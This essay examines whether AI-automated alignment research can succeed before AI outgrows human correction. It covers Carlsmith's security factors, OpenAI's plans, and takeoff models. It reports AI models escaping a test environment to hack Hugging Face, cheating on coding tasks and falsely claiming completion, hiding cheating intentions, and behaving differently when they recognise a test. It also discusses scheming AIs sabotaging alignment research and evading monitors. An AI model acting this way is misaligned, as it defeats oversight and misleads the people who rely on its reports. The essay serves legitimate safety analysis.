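# Whether AI-driven alignment research can succeed before AI systems become too capable to correct

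## The plan to use AI for alignment research and the window it depends on

AI alignment research is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend and checking that they do. People still direct this research, with growing help from AI. Some leading AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, want AI systems to do most of it. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI repeated its target of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and noted that such a system could also be an automated alignment researcher.

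The plan depends on AI systems finishing the alignment research before their more capable successors become too capable for people to correct. Even if AI systems can do in months the alignment research that would take people years, they can also speed up the rest of AI research, so those successors will arrive sooner. OpenAI wrote that "we cannot assume that progress in alignment and safety will keep pace", and Fortune (2026) reported the same doubt among many AI safety experts.

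### Alignment, correction and automated AI research

In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, distinguishes goal alignment from value alignment. Goal alignment is whether an AI tries to accomplish the goal in front of it. Value alignment is whether it holds to a set of principles and still acts sensibly when its instructions conflict or when a situation is unlike any in its training. When Pachocki discusses the long term, he means value alignment. It is hard to secure because developers reward good behaviour in the situations they have thought of and depend on it carrying over to others, which does not always happen. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pachocki thinks the agents respected a boundary against manipulating people to get in, but took other actions that went against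 the spirit of their training.

A *correctable* AI system (researchers often say "corrigible") is one that people can reliably monitor, retrain or shut down without it resisting or evading them. This is a lower bar than alignment. The plan can start from imperfectly aligned AI because people can live with a system whose goals are slightly off as long as they can notice and fix the fault. A system might be correctable because it is disposed to accept correction, or because it lacks the means to prevent it. In *AI for AI safety* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses these two routes as motivation control and option control, and doubts that option control alone will be enough for AI far beyond human ability.

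*Automated AI R&D* means AI systems doing the research and engineering that produce better AI systems. Part of this already exists. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Much alignment research involves the same work as other AI research, such as writing code, running experiments on models and interpreting the results. An AI that can do this work can probably do a good deal of alignment research too.

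### The window and its two limits

The *correctable window* is the range of capability in which AI is strong enough to be useful for alignment research and people can still reliably correct it. Above that range, people may no longer be able to catch an AI's mistakes or shut it down. The term also refers to the time that AI development spends in the range, which depends on the speed of progress. A range that takes two years to cross at one pace takes four months at six times that pace.

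Both limits of the window can move. The lower one, the capability at which models become useful for alignment research, depends on how well developers can draw out a model's abilities, a process called elicitation. A model may know enough to run a good alignment experiment and still produce plausible but worthless work, because its training rewarded work that looked convincing or because it had poor instructions and tools. Better training and prompting get useful work out of a weaker model, which lowers the limit and opens the window sooner.

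The upper limit rises with safety progress and better safeguards. Closer monitoring makes evasion harder, and stronger computer security makes it harder for an AI to copy itself onto machines its developer does not control. Carlsmith points out that AI labour can help to build these defences, so work done early in the window can keep it open for longer. But the limit can also fall. OpenAI's main plan for monitoring its models is to read their written reasoning, and Pachocki reports that the company can rely on this less and less as models improve.

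Neither limit is sharp. AI already helps alignment researchers in small ways, such as checking transcripts for cheating and labelling parts of neural networks, so its usefulness is increasing gradually. The upper limit is harder to locate because an AI that could evade its overseers might not reveal that it could.

### Carlsmith's security factors and sweet spot

An earlier essay in the same series by Carlsmith puts AI capability on a single scale and marks two points on it for each developer. The *capability frontier* is the most powerful system that the developer has built or deployed so far. The *safety range* extends up to the most powerful system that it could build and deploy safely. Avoiding disaster means keeping the frontier inside the range, and three "security factors" determine whether that happens:

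- **Safety progress** extends the range. It covers research on controlling what an AI wants, and measures that restrict what it could do if it went wrong, including better defences in the outside world.
- **Risk evaluation** keeps track of the range and the frontier, and forecasts where the next system will fall. Tests for dangerous capabilities belong here, as do structured arguments that a given system is safe.
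- **Capability restraint** holds the frontier back when the range has not caught up. It might come from one company's caution, from agreements between companies, from limits on computing power or from government enforcement.

Carlsmith's analogy is an expedition into a dark cave where patches of slime give off poison gas when touched. Safety progress is the lamp that melts the slime, risk evaluation is a weak flashlight, and capability restraint is the ability to stand still until the way is clear. Safety progress raises the window's upper limit, risk evaluation measures how close people are to that limit, and restraint sets how fast they approach it.

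AI labour could strengthen all three factors, and Carlsmith regards automated alignment research as its most important use. He describes a contest between one feedback loop that improves AI capability and another that improves safety. In the "sweet spot", frontier AI is capable enough to improve the security factors radically, if people can elicit that ability. The countermeasures in place must also leave these systems no more than a trivial chance of disempowering humanity if they tried.

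The second condition is easier to meet than correctability. An AI could evade a monitor, or quietly do bad alignment research, well before it could take over the world. So AIs may become too capable to correct while they are still in Carlsmith's sweet spot.

Carlsmith calls the stage past the sweet spot the "spicy zone". AIs there could disempower humanity, and people depend on them to choose not to. The danger grows as the AIs have more and easier ways of doing so, and as fewer of them would have to cooperate. AI can still help with safety in this zone, but only if earlier work has made its motives trustworthy. Such an AI might well accept correction, but people would be counting on its goodwill, so the upper limit depends heavily on what "reliably" means in its definition.

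If people can manage only a limited amount of restraint, Carlsmith sees a case for using it inside the sweet spot. During an earlier pause, AI could not help much with alignment research, and during a later one, researchers would be working alongside systems that could take over. He does not think the case is decisive, because restraint may get easier with practice and people have good reason to distrust a developer who races ahead while promising to stop at the last moment.

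He is also unsure that the sweet spot will exist. AIs might become dangerous when they become useful, or earlier. Developers might pass through the sweet spot too quickly for it to matter much. Or there could be enough time, but nobody manages to get good safety work out of the models.

A reader commented beneath the essay that each developer has its own frontier and its own safety range, and that humanity's survival depends on all of them. Carlsmith replied that the earlier essay acknowledges this and that he had left out some detail for simplicity. That is reasonable for a toy model, but the objection also applies to the window. A careful company can keep its own systems correctable and still run out of time because a rival does not. The single scale also obscures the difference between skill at alignment research and skill at evading control, and there is no guarantee that AI systems will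 develop the first before the second.

### From Leike's minimal system to the present plan

Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, made an early case for the plan in *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022). In software start-ups, a minimal viable product is the simplest version of a product that is good enough to use. Leike argued that people may be unable to fully solve alignment unaided, but that they only need an AI system aligned well enough to speed up research on aligning the next, more capable one.

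Such a system would not have to be smarter than the best human experts, because it could work faster and try many things in parallel. It would not need access to the open internet, or to reveal all its knowledge. Leike also argued that judging an idea is often easier than having it, so researchers could ask a model for a hundred alignment ideas, or a million, and keep the best. He thought a shortage of skilled people was the main thing holding alignment research back, and that automation would let a company turn computing power into alignment progress instead. He conceded a serious drawback, which is that by the time AI makes significant contributions to alignment research, it will probably be automating machine-learning research in general. On that view, the period when AI can help with alignment begins at about the time AI progress speeds up.

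OpenAI adopted the idea in July 2023, when *Introducing Superalignment* announced a new team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's co-founder and chief scientist. The team aimed to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", then run it on vast amounts of computing power and use it to align superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, step by step. It planned to have AI systems help people evaluate work too difficult for them to judge alone, to automate the search for bad behaviour, and to deliberately train misaligned models to see whether its methods caught them. The team gave itself four years to solve the core technical problems, and OpenAI pledged the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by then.

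The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the group of about 25 and reassigned its members. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cited half a dozen people familiar with the team who said it never received anything close to the promised share, and that management repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. One said nobody had ever settled what the pledge meant. It could have been 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or almost nothing until the last year. These sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment, but Leike said publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". The team did publish experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one.

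Work on the plan continued after the Superalignment team ended. Leike now leads a group at Anthropic that works on how to align an automated alignment researcher. OpenAI returned to the goal in a broader form. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in an October 2025 livestream that the company might plausibly have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028 (Engadget, 2026). OpenAI now aims for an AI researcher that can also work on alignment, whereas Superalignment aimed to build an alignment researcher first. Neither *Research acceleration* nor *An Alien Mind* repeats the 2023 pledge of a fixed share of compute. Superalignment's four years run out in July 2027, eight months before OpenAI expects to have the researcher that was supposed to do the alignment work.

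OpenAI's Pachocki wants to combine automated alignment research with a slower pace of development. He believes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

### Milestones and the four quantities to compare

Forecasters need names for the points that AI passes on the way up. The AI Futures Project, a group that models the speed of AI progress, defined three useful ones in its *AI Futures Model* (2025), and has since restated the first two as a choice that a company would make:

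- **Automated Coder (AC):** AI that can do all of a company's coding. The company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- **Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR):** AI that can do all of the research as well. In the wording of Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.
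- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI):** AI that equals or beats the best human experts in nearly every kind of cognitive work.

SAR differs from AC in research taste, the skill of choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. Lifland and colleagues expect SAR in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. *Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from automating AI research to far exceeding human experts.

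None of these milestones is defined in terms of alignment or correction, so they do not mark the limits of the window by themselves. An AC would already help a lot with alignment work that consists mostly of running experiments. A SAR could do the rest, if people can judge its alignment research as well as they judge its other research. The upper limit is more of a guess, but without much stronger safeguards it plausibly lies at or below the level of a TED-AI, which would match the best human scientists, hackers and persuaders.

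Whether the plan succeeds then depends on how long the window lasts, how fast AI systems do alignment work, what share of resources alignment receives, and how much work the problem needs. Roughly, the product of the first three has to exceed the fourth. Suppose the window lasts six months, AI makes alignment research go twenty times as fast, and alignment keeps its earlier share of computing power and staff. That amounts to ten years of work at the old pace, or about five if the share is halved. Both amounts would be enough if the problem needs three years of work, but too little if it needs thirty.

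Those figures only illustrate the arithmetic, and the amount of work needed is the hardest of the four to estimate. Carlsmith treats the difficulty of alignment as part of a "problem profile" that people can discover but not change. People have some control over the other three, but changing one can affect another. For example, holding AI at a fixed capability lengthens the window, but the alignment work then has to rely on AIs of that capability.

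## Arguments that alignment research will or will not keep pace

Whether alignment research keeps pace depends largely on which of Carlsmith's two feedback loops runs faster. In the capability loop, AI systems help build more capable AI, which is better at building the next generation. In the safety loop, people use AI systems they can safely handle to improve alignment methods, tests for danger and ways of slowing development. Those improvements let people safely use more capable systems, which can do more of the same work.

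The safety loop can succeed in two ways. It can outpace the capability loop, so that researchers always know how to make the next system safe before a company builds it. Or it can help people restrain the capability loop when researchers don't yet know how to make the next system safe. Carlsmith suggests that AI could help with restraint by designing chips that monitor how their owners use them, finding deals that rival developers would both accept, and forecasting what will happen if a company builds the next system.

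The safety loop looks more fragile than the capability loop. A better AI researcher directly helps build a still better one, whereas an advance in alignment mostly lets people use a stronger AI that capability research has to supply. In Carlsmith's bad case, AI does most of the capability work while people, who are slow and scarce, still do most of the alignment work. He expects AI to become too capable to control soon after that, unless alignment turns out to be easy or developers hold back a great deal.

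### How a lag survives automation

Suppose that, at the pace of research before AI sped it up, AI would take five years to reach the upper limit of the correctable window. Suppose also that alignment research needs eight years at that pace to be ready for AI of that level. Different speed-ups then give these results:

| Speed-up of capability research | Speed-up of alignment research | Time until AI reaches the limit | Alignment work left at that point | Time needed to finish it |
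| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | None | 5 years | 3 years' worth | 3 years |
| 10 times | 10 times | 6 months | 3 years' worth | Under 4 months |
| 10 times | 4 times | 6 months | 6 years' worth | 18 months |
| 5 times | 10 times | 1 year | None | Finished 2 months early |

If alignment research has eight years of work left and capability research has five, alignment will be three years of work short when capability research finishes. Speeding both up equally, whether twofold or a hundredfold, doesn't change that shortfall. To finish first, alignment research has to speed up more than 1.6 times as much as capability research. Automation therefore preserves the lag if it helps both equally, reduces it if it helps alignment more, and increases it if it helps capability more.

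The lag does get shorter in calendar time. With equal tenfold speed-ups, alignment could catch up during a four-month pause, compared with three years without automation. But every leading developer would have to pause, and AI near the limit would have to keep doing alignment work that people can trust. The example also treats the amount of work as fixed. More capable AI has more ways to misbehave, so the remaining work may grow even as alignment researchers make progress.

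A company can increase the ratio of alignment to capability labour by reassigning AI systems. People need years to retrain for a new field, but a company could move AI systems from capability work to alignment work in a day, if the systems can do both. If 90% of a company's AI research labour goes to capability and 10% to alignment, moving another ten percentage points to alignment doubles the alignment labour and reduces capability labour by only a ninth.

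A company that shifts AI labor from capabilities to alignment research falls behind rivals that don't, and a capability lead compounds. Several companies will probably automate their research at around the same time, so most of the leading ones would have to make the same choice for alignment research to keep pace. The record is not encouraging, since OpenAI reportedly never gave its Superalignment team the computing power it had promised.

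### Which alignment research people can check

How much AI speeds up a kind of research depends heavily on whether people can tell good work from bad. If developers can grade a task, they can train an AI on it, or try different prompts and tools and keep what works. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), sorts research into three kinds by how people check it.

Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how hard it is to evaluate. The easiest kind is "number-go-up" research, where people only need to check whether a measure improved, such as a model's error in predicting internet text. In "normal science", which includes most of physics and biology, people have to judge whether an experiment was sound and what its result means. They still have a good record of reaching agreement, because they can run more experiments and check one another's mathematics. In "conceptual research",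 such as philosophy or long-range forecasting, they can only think and argue, and disagreements last for generations. An idea's category depends on the available checks and has little to do with how clever the idea is. Einstein's theory of relativity counts as normal science because other physicists could test its predictions.

Capability research is mostly "number-go-up" work, which improves a measurable score, with some normal science, which involves experiments that need more interpretation. Alignment research includes both, along with conceptual work. Researchers can measure how often a model cheats on its tasks and train it to lower the measured rate. They can also run experiments like one Carlsmith cites, in which a model trained not to write down its intention to cheat learned to hide the intention and kept cheating. Conceptual work includes figuring out how an AI that does not exist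 yet might go wrong and whether a method would still work on it. Carlsmith expects that people will need this kind of work on the way to safe superintelligence.

Owen Cotton-Barratt's *Three types of automated alignment work* (2026) divides the field by purpose. Empirical alignment research involves designing and running experiments towards a given aim. Conceptual alignment research involves working out what the aim should be and how to measure it. Direct alignment work involves making a particular AI system more aligned, for example by checking its training data or supervising it during training.

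Cotton-Barratt counts benchmark design as conceptual research, although researchers now do it alongside their experiments and often find it the hardest part. He expects AI agents to be able to raise scores on alignment benchmarks soon, because that takes nearly the same abilities as automated capability research. He therefore sees little need to speed up the automation of experiments, and thinks researchers should put more effort into specifying which scores are worth raising.

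Researchers could become better at direct work, meaning devising training that produces aligned systems, than at measuring how aligned those systems are. Cotton-Barratt notes that optimizing for the best available measure could then give a worse system than following their best guess about which training works. Good direct work might also keep each new generation of AI safe for a while, but without conceptual progress, people would have little reason to be confident that the same methods will work on the next one.

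David Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, attached rough speeds to a similar division in March 2026:

| Kind of work | Example from alignment | How soon AI takes it over |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Carrying out a specified task | Running a set of tests on a new model | Almost entirely within 6 to 12 months |
| Open-ended technical work in one field | Designing a new test for flattery | Week-long tasks in machine learning by mid-2027, on a middle forecast |
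| Turning a vague worry into a precise question | Defining deceptive alignment well enough to test for it | About a twofold gain, with no large jump within 18 months |
| Judging what to work on | Choosing which threats the field should study | Probably last |

Africa believes that most of his team's research agendas are stuck at the third of these stages. Three of the five explicitly lacked the right precise questions. If he is right, the field as a whole will not speed up much even if experiments take almost no time or effort. If a project spends half its time finding the right question, and AI only doubles the speed of that work, the whole project can go at most four times as fast, however quickly AI does the rest.

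The forecast for routine work has held up fairly well so far, since OpenAI's research intern, which does roughly that kind of task, arrived six months later. The twofold figure is much less certain. Africa could cite benchmarks for the technical work, but called the numerical evidence on formulating questions "thin". He also thought that better ways of checking claims about alignment could suddenly make much of that work automatable too.

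### Why capability research may speed up more

Simon Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, expects an "asymmetric speedup", in which automation speeds up capability research more than alignment research. An automated researcher can try to improve scores on benchmarks for coding, mathematics and reasoning. The strongest public models solved about 20% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, when it came out in 2024, and several passed 85% by early 2026. Researchers have few such scores for whether an AI deceives people, seeks power or accepts correction, and they do not fully agree on what some of those terms mean.

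Lermen argues that alignment tests are easier to fool than capability benchmarks, because an AI can act aligned without being aligned but cannot fake high performance. A capable model may recognise a test and behave better during it. Lermen cites Anthropic's study of its Mythos Preview model, in which tools that read the model's internal activity found signs that it recognised the test in 29% of transcripts, though the model mentioned this in only about 1%. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signal, the model misbehaved somewhat more.

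AI systems can fake results in capability research as well as in alignment research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples. But capability researchers tend to discover fake results soon afterwards, when the software breaks or the new model turns out no better than the old one, which gives them an advantage over alignment researchers.

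Carlsmith points out that a failed training run costs time and money but researchers can try again, while a mistake in the argument that an AI is safe to deploy might not allow a second attempt. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note for the Alignment Team at the UK government's AI Security Institute, argues that an AI can learn a task quickly if it can see how its attempts turn out, but that alignment may have few tasks where finding out is safe. For example, the most direct test of whether an AI would seize power is to give it the chance. Lermen adds that a strongly superhuman AI that failed such a test might be able to stop people from retraining it or going back to an earlier model.

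Sabotage would widen the gap further. An AI is *scheming* if it secretly pursues its own goals while appearing to cooperate. Such an AI would have a reason to do alignment research badly, because good alignment research might expose or change its goals, but no similar reason to do capability research badly. Carlsmith calls this "differential sabotage". This risk arises only if the AIs doing the research are scheming, so it adds to the other asymmetries but gives no reason to expect them.

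Other differences favour alignment research. Many alignment experiments need much less computing power than capability experiments, and conceptual work needs hardly any, so extra AI labour should speed up alignment research more, if the labour is good enough. Research on pre-training, the huge first stage of training a model, has excellent metrics but depends on expensive runs, so it may speed up less than work on making AI run more cheaply, where engineers can see within hours whether an idea helped. But capability research has more money and far more published code and papers for an AI to learn from.

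These factors suggest that the quickest gains will come in engineering work on capability, such as training efficiency and the software that lets models act as agents. Gains in safety work that resembles engineering, such as testing for dangerous abilities, should follow soon after and may come before those in pre-training research. Alignment theory probably comes last. This order depends on how much each factor counts, and the weights are guesses. Someone who expects a shortage of computing power to hold back capability research can reasonably put several kinds of safety work ahead of it.

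### Errors that survive review

Bowkis and colleagues at the AI Security Institute argue that automating alignment research could end in disaster even if no AI is scheming. In the plan they examine, one generation of AI works with people to align the next. Together they produce an "overall safety assessment", an estimate of how likely it is that the next generation is not scheming. If the estimate is high enough, developers deploy the new AI and use it to help align its successor. Each generation must be a small enough advance that the current one can do the research needed to align it.

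Bowkis and colleagues are more worried that AI-driven alignment research will produce an assessment that looks convincing but is wrong than that it will fail to find a way to align the next AI. If nobody found a way, people would at least know that they had failed, and could stop.

They expect this because alignment research includes many "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks". A fuzzy task has no clear criteria for success. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge, such as saying whether a photograph contains a bus. In others, human judgement is systematically wrong, so asking more people does not fix the error. Deciding what can be inferred about a much stronger model from an experiment on a weak one is probably such a task. Even work that looks routine, such as searching for bad behaviour in a model, involves dozens of small decisions about what to look for and how to interpret the results.

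Adding up the evidence is another such task. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest the next AI is not scheming, and that all rely on the same theory of how models behave. Even if each paper is sound on its own terms, the overall assessment could be badly wrong because they share that theory. For illustration, suppose that scheming starts at even odds, and that each paper's result is twice as likely if the AI is not scheming. If the papers are independent, together they bring the odds to 1,024 to 1 against scheming, a chance of less than 0.1%. But suppose a careful reviewer would still put a one-in-ten chance on the shared theory being false, in which case the papers are uninformative. The chance of scheming is then about 5%, roughly fifty times higher than if the papers were independent.

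Human research has the same weakness. Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why AI research might be worse:

- Training rewards the AI for work that reviewers approve of, so the errors that remain will tend to be ones that reviewers miss.
- An AI can make mistakes that would not occur to a person. It might name a file "scheming_test.py", for example, and so reveal the purpose of the test to the model taking it.
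- Copies of one model share their training and will often make the same error.
- Aligning superintelligence may call for arguments that people cannot follow.
- People under pressure to review a flood of work will check it less well.

Lermen calculates that ten thousand AI researchers, each producing a thousand tokens (short pieces of text) a second, would write about a trillion tokens a day. A thousand people reading full time get through about a hundred million words a day, so they would see roughly one part in ten thousand of the output, although most of it would be routine working that nobody needs to read.

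Scientists usually recover from bad judgement because later work exposes it. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travelled through an invisible aether, until experiments and then relativity persuaded them otherwise. Alignment researchers cannot count on recovering this way, because they might discover their mistake only after a misaligned AI has been released.

Bowkis and colleagues see two possible ways to get good judgement out of AI. Developers could train it on tasks that people can grade and hope that the skill carries over to similar but harder ones. But checking whether it did requires grading the harder tasks. They could also use *scalable oversight*, in which AI helps people judge work that is too difficult for them alone. In a debate, for instance, two AIs argue opposite sides and a person decides one small point that the dispute depends on. Existing methods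 of this kind assume that someone can judge the small points correctly and that the answers combine simply. Both assumptions may fail in a safety assessment.

The warning about false confidence is persuasive, and it changes how to measure alignment progress, because producing ten times as many papers does not speed up research tenfold if nobody can tell which ones are right. It is less clear that AI research will contain more hidden errors than human research. Developers could use models with different training to check one another, and could have AI teams repeat every important experiment, which human researchers seldom have time to do. Bowkis and colleagues offer no comparison of the two error rates, but they propose experiments that would help, such as giving non-experts AI assistance on problems where experts already know the answer.

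### Grounds for expecting alignment to keep up

Carlsmith thinks that people have "a real shot" at safely automating alignment research, partly because poor evaluation also slows capability research. Models that cheat on coding tasks are a daily nuisance to capability researchers, and if an AI praises its developers' mistaken ideas about how to build better AI, their plan will fail. Companies also want AI to design drugs and business strategies, which are hard to evaluate too. They therefore have strong commercial reasons to improve evaluation, and some of their solutions should help alignment.

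Carlsmith cautions that general solutions to automating hard-to-grade research may not help alignment research enough. During a rapid takeoff, a company may automate capability research first and leave biology for later, so these solutions could arrive when little time is left. The company might also achieve this by training more powerful AI on easily graded tasks until the ability spreads to other fields, and a more powerful AI is more likely to be scheming. Even then, conceptual alignment research may be harder to judge than biology or drug design.

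His better argument is about empirical alignment research, which he considers about as easy to check as ordinary science. Alignment researchers can examine every part of the system they study and repeat an experiment thousands of times, which neuroscientists cannot do with a brain. Their experiments also run at computer speed. If AI could do this work as well as the best human experts, it could do a vast amount of it, and much of that could go into better ways to judge conceptual work.

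Carlsmith gives examples of experiments that researchers could run. They could keep recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can use the AI to reach those results. They could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and measure which kinds of AI assistance help people find them. They could also train an AI on easy problems and test it on harder ones that they can still grade, to learn how it might do on problems they can't.

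Experiments with automated researchers already give some support to the empirical part. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) limits its results to failures that existing benchmarks or auditing tools can measure, and cautions that the results may not carry over to open-ended research.

The immediate goal is also lower than aligning superintelligence. Carlsmith focuses on building an AI that matches the best human experts at alignment research, which is his version of Leike's minimal system. He argues that this is no harder than aligning superintelligence, so people who could do the latter on their own could certainly build this AI, and would finish sooner with its help. People who could not align superintelligence unaided might still manage to build it. He is cautiously optimistic that building it does not require great conceptual advances, much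 as developers do not need to make new discoveries in physics to build an AI that can do physics.

This answers the objection that the plan is circular, but it does not fully answer Bowkis and colleagues. Carlsmith accepts that the case for trusting the first such AI is partly conceptual, because someone has to combine many kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk. People would have to get that judgement right with only weaker AI to help them. Optimists think this is manageable because the AI would not yet be superhuman and people could recognise its mistakes. Pessimists expect the first assessment to contain the same hidden errors as later ones.

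It is also hard to check what an AI has left out. Researchers can usually confirm a flaw that an AI points out in a paper, but if it reports no flaws, they have to trust it or do the search themselves. Much conceptual work consists of noticing that something is missing. This is also true of capability research, so it doesn't by itself favour either side, but an unnoticed gap in a safety argument does more harm.

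Capability researchers may lose some of their speed advantage over alignment researchers as AI improves. A new model that can work on its own for a week takes about a week to test on tasks of that length. Its developers must either wait or find a shorter test that predicts the result of the longer one, which requires judgement. Many alignment experiments study behaviour that appears within minutes. This difference could narrow the gap in speed, though it would not help determine whether an AI would misuse power if it had some.

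People can also shift effort towards the parts of alignment research that will lag. Cotton-Barratt suggests collecting good examples of conceptual research to train models on, and building benchmarks for it. Africa would stop paying for people to implement experiments and instead fund senior researchers with good judgement, who can direct many AI agents. Both steps are cheap compared with building a frontier model. Cotton-Barratt warns that an AI with better conceptual abilities would also be useful for some dangerous technologies.

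### Institutions as the bottleneck

Most of these arguments assume that better AI would speed up alignment research if people could check the results. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, disputes this. It rejects what it calls the "big" claim, that a lack of capable AI is what limits alignment research, so the research will become more productive as the risk grows. Some forecasters have concluded from this claim that most alignment work will happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months. The paper argues that the main obstacles are structural, and that progress depends on building up institutions that can do the research.

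If AI makes 80% of a project instantaneous and the other 20% takes as long as before, the project goes five times as fast. A more capable AI cannot speed it up further unless it also shortens the remaining 20%, which might be getting access to a company's models, waiting for approval or finding someone qualified to review the work. If researchers had only six months, a few weeks' delay at each stage would use up much of that time.

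Capability research also has institutional delays, but companies have far more reason to remove them. The Superalignment team's reported shortage of chips fits the paper's thesis. Africa reports that Anthropic attributed the remaining limits on its own automation to AI systems lacking context and tools. A company can supply both without waiting for a better model.

The paper's claim is less convincing for conceptual research. If no AI can yet judge which definition of deception is right, more staff and quicker approvals will not change that. Intelligence could be limiting some parts of the work and institutions others. But if institutions are even half of the problem, waiting for a burst of AI progress is a poor plan, because a company cannot build a good review process in the same few months it needs to use it.

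### Whether people must make the main advance themselves

Some researchers think that using AI to solve alignment gets the order wrong, because AI will be unhelpful or unsafe for alignment research until people have already made radical progress on alignment. Carlsmith quotes Leahy and colleagues, who wrote in 2024 that in the usual story alignment "gets implicitly solved" without anyone explaining how.

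Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. According to a footnote in the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, they believed that humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of intelligence. They wanted to enhance human cognition first, for example by uploading minds to computers, and leave alignment to the smarter people who resulted. That would take a long time, so it would need a long global pause in AI development.

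The disagreement is about whether an AI can be useful for alignment research before anyone has aligned it well. If the important work is conceptual, researchers have to rely on the AI's honesty and judgement, and MIRI's view that alignment has to come first looks right. If much of the important work is experimental, researchers can use an AI they don't trust and check what it produces.

Carlsmith is unsure that AI systems will ever be both capable enough to help with alignment research and safe enough to use for it, but thinks it would be foolish to rule out their help now. A pause long enough for human enhancement would be very hard to achieve, and AI could also assist that route by speeding up the neuroscience behind it. Automated experiments might also produce evidence that alignment is as hard as MIRI thinks, which could persuade governments to pause. These are good reasons to try automated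 alignment research, but weaker reasons to keep building more capable AI in the meantime, since today's systems can already run many of those experiments.

Vincent Conitzer's *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) considers AI that builds better AI, which builds better AI in turn. Conitzer, a computer scientist who works on game theory, welcomes AI help with alignment but writes that fully automating the research "seems a contradiction in terms". He argues that creating the automated alignment researcher would be the last alignment work people do. Once they start the process and step away, the combined system is either aligned with humanity or not.

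He allows a possible exception for an AI that consults faithful simulations of people as it works, since that would arguably count as further human input. Nobody can build such simulations today. An imperfect one would be a learned model of people, which developers would have to get right in advance, like everything else.

Conitzer is correct that people cannot automate the last human decision, but that decision may be easier than the whole alignment problem. An AI might need only enough honesty and competence to notice its own faults and correct them in its successors. Cotton-Barratt describes a similar process, in which an AI that cares about being aligned examines each change to itself and gradually becomes more aligned. He admits that it would be difficult to know whether a given AI had started out well enough. How good the start has to be is an empirical question, so calling the idea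 contradictory doesn't settle it.

The objection also applies only where people step away. Carlsmith distinguishes having an AI that can do alignment research at the level of top experts from handoff. People could let the AI carry on without waiting for their approval, read the work as it appears, and step in when they see something wrong. Conitzer doubts that this would last, because the process may move too fast or grow too complicated for people to follow, and because people tend to defer to machines. He asks whether a judge will ever go against an AI that has labelled a defendant "high-risk."

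Conitzer also doubts that people understand the problem well enough to make that last decision soon. In October 2026 he joined a working group at an event run by FAR.AI, an AI safety non-profit, to list the conditions under which starting recursive self-improvement would make sense. The suggestions ranged from fixing weaknesses in computer security to ensuring that the AI did not take over most of the universe with space probes. He thinks they differed so much because members had different outcomes in mind, and he wants people to be able to think clearly about those outcomes before they start the process.

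## Models of how long the window lasts at different takeoff speeds

People will have less time to think such questions through if AI progress speeds up sharply once AI systems do the research. Forecasters use growth models to estimate how sharp the speed-up would be. Economists first built these models to explain how research raises a country's output. The models leave out people's ability to correct AI systems, and most leave out alignment research. But a reader can still use them to estimate how long the correctable window lasts by guessing how many times AI capability doubles between the window's two limits.

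### Slow and fast takeoff

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine more intelligent than people could design better machines, and that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI took up the idea in the 2000s and popularised the phrase "recursive self-improvement". He expected AI to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it very quickly, perhaps in weeks or less. Part of his evidence was that human brains are about three times the size of chimpanzee brains and similar in design, yet only people built cities. He also thought that a process that improves itself should either stall or accelerate sharply, because steady growth would need a finely tuned rate of diminishing returns.

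Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argued in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that AI's effect on the world should grow continuously, because before anyone builds an AI with an explosive effect, someone will build a slightly worse one with nearly as large an effect. He called a takeoff slow if the world economy doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At recent growth rates a doubling takes more than twenty years, so even his slow takeoff would be extremely fast.

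If Christiano is right about takeoff speeds, AI systems that can do useful alignment work should appear well before dangerous ones, and researchers may have years to use them. If Yudkowsky is right, AI systems might become too capable to correct before anyone has organised that work.

### Returns to software research

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson framed much of this dispute around the returns to software research, *r*, in a 2025 report for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI. *r* is the number of times the capability of AI software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles, so capability grows in proportion to total effort raised to the power *r*. Capability here means how much research labour the software gets out of a given stock of chips.

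Suppose AI does all the research and the company gets no new chips. If its software becomes twice as capable, the company has twice as much AI labour. At r = 1, each doubling of A needs twice as much research as the last, and twice as much labour is available to do it, so every doubling takes the same time. At r = 2, each doubling needs only 1.4 times as much research as the last, so progress speeds up. At r = 0.7, each doubling needs 2.7 times as much, so progress slows down even though AI labour keeps growing.

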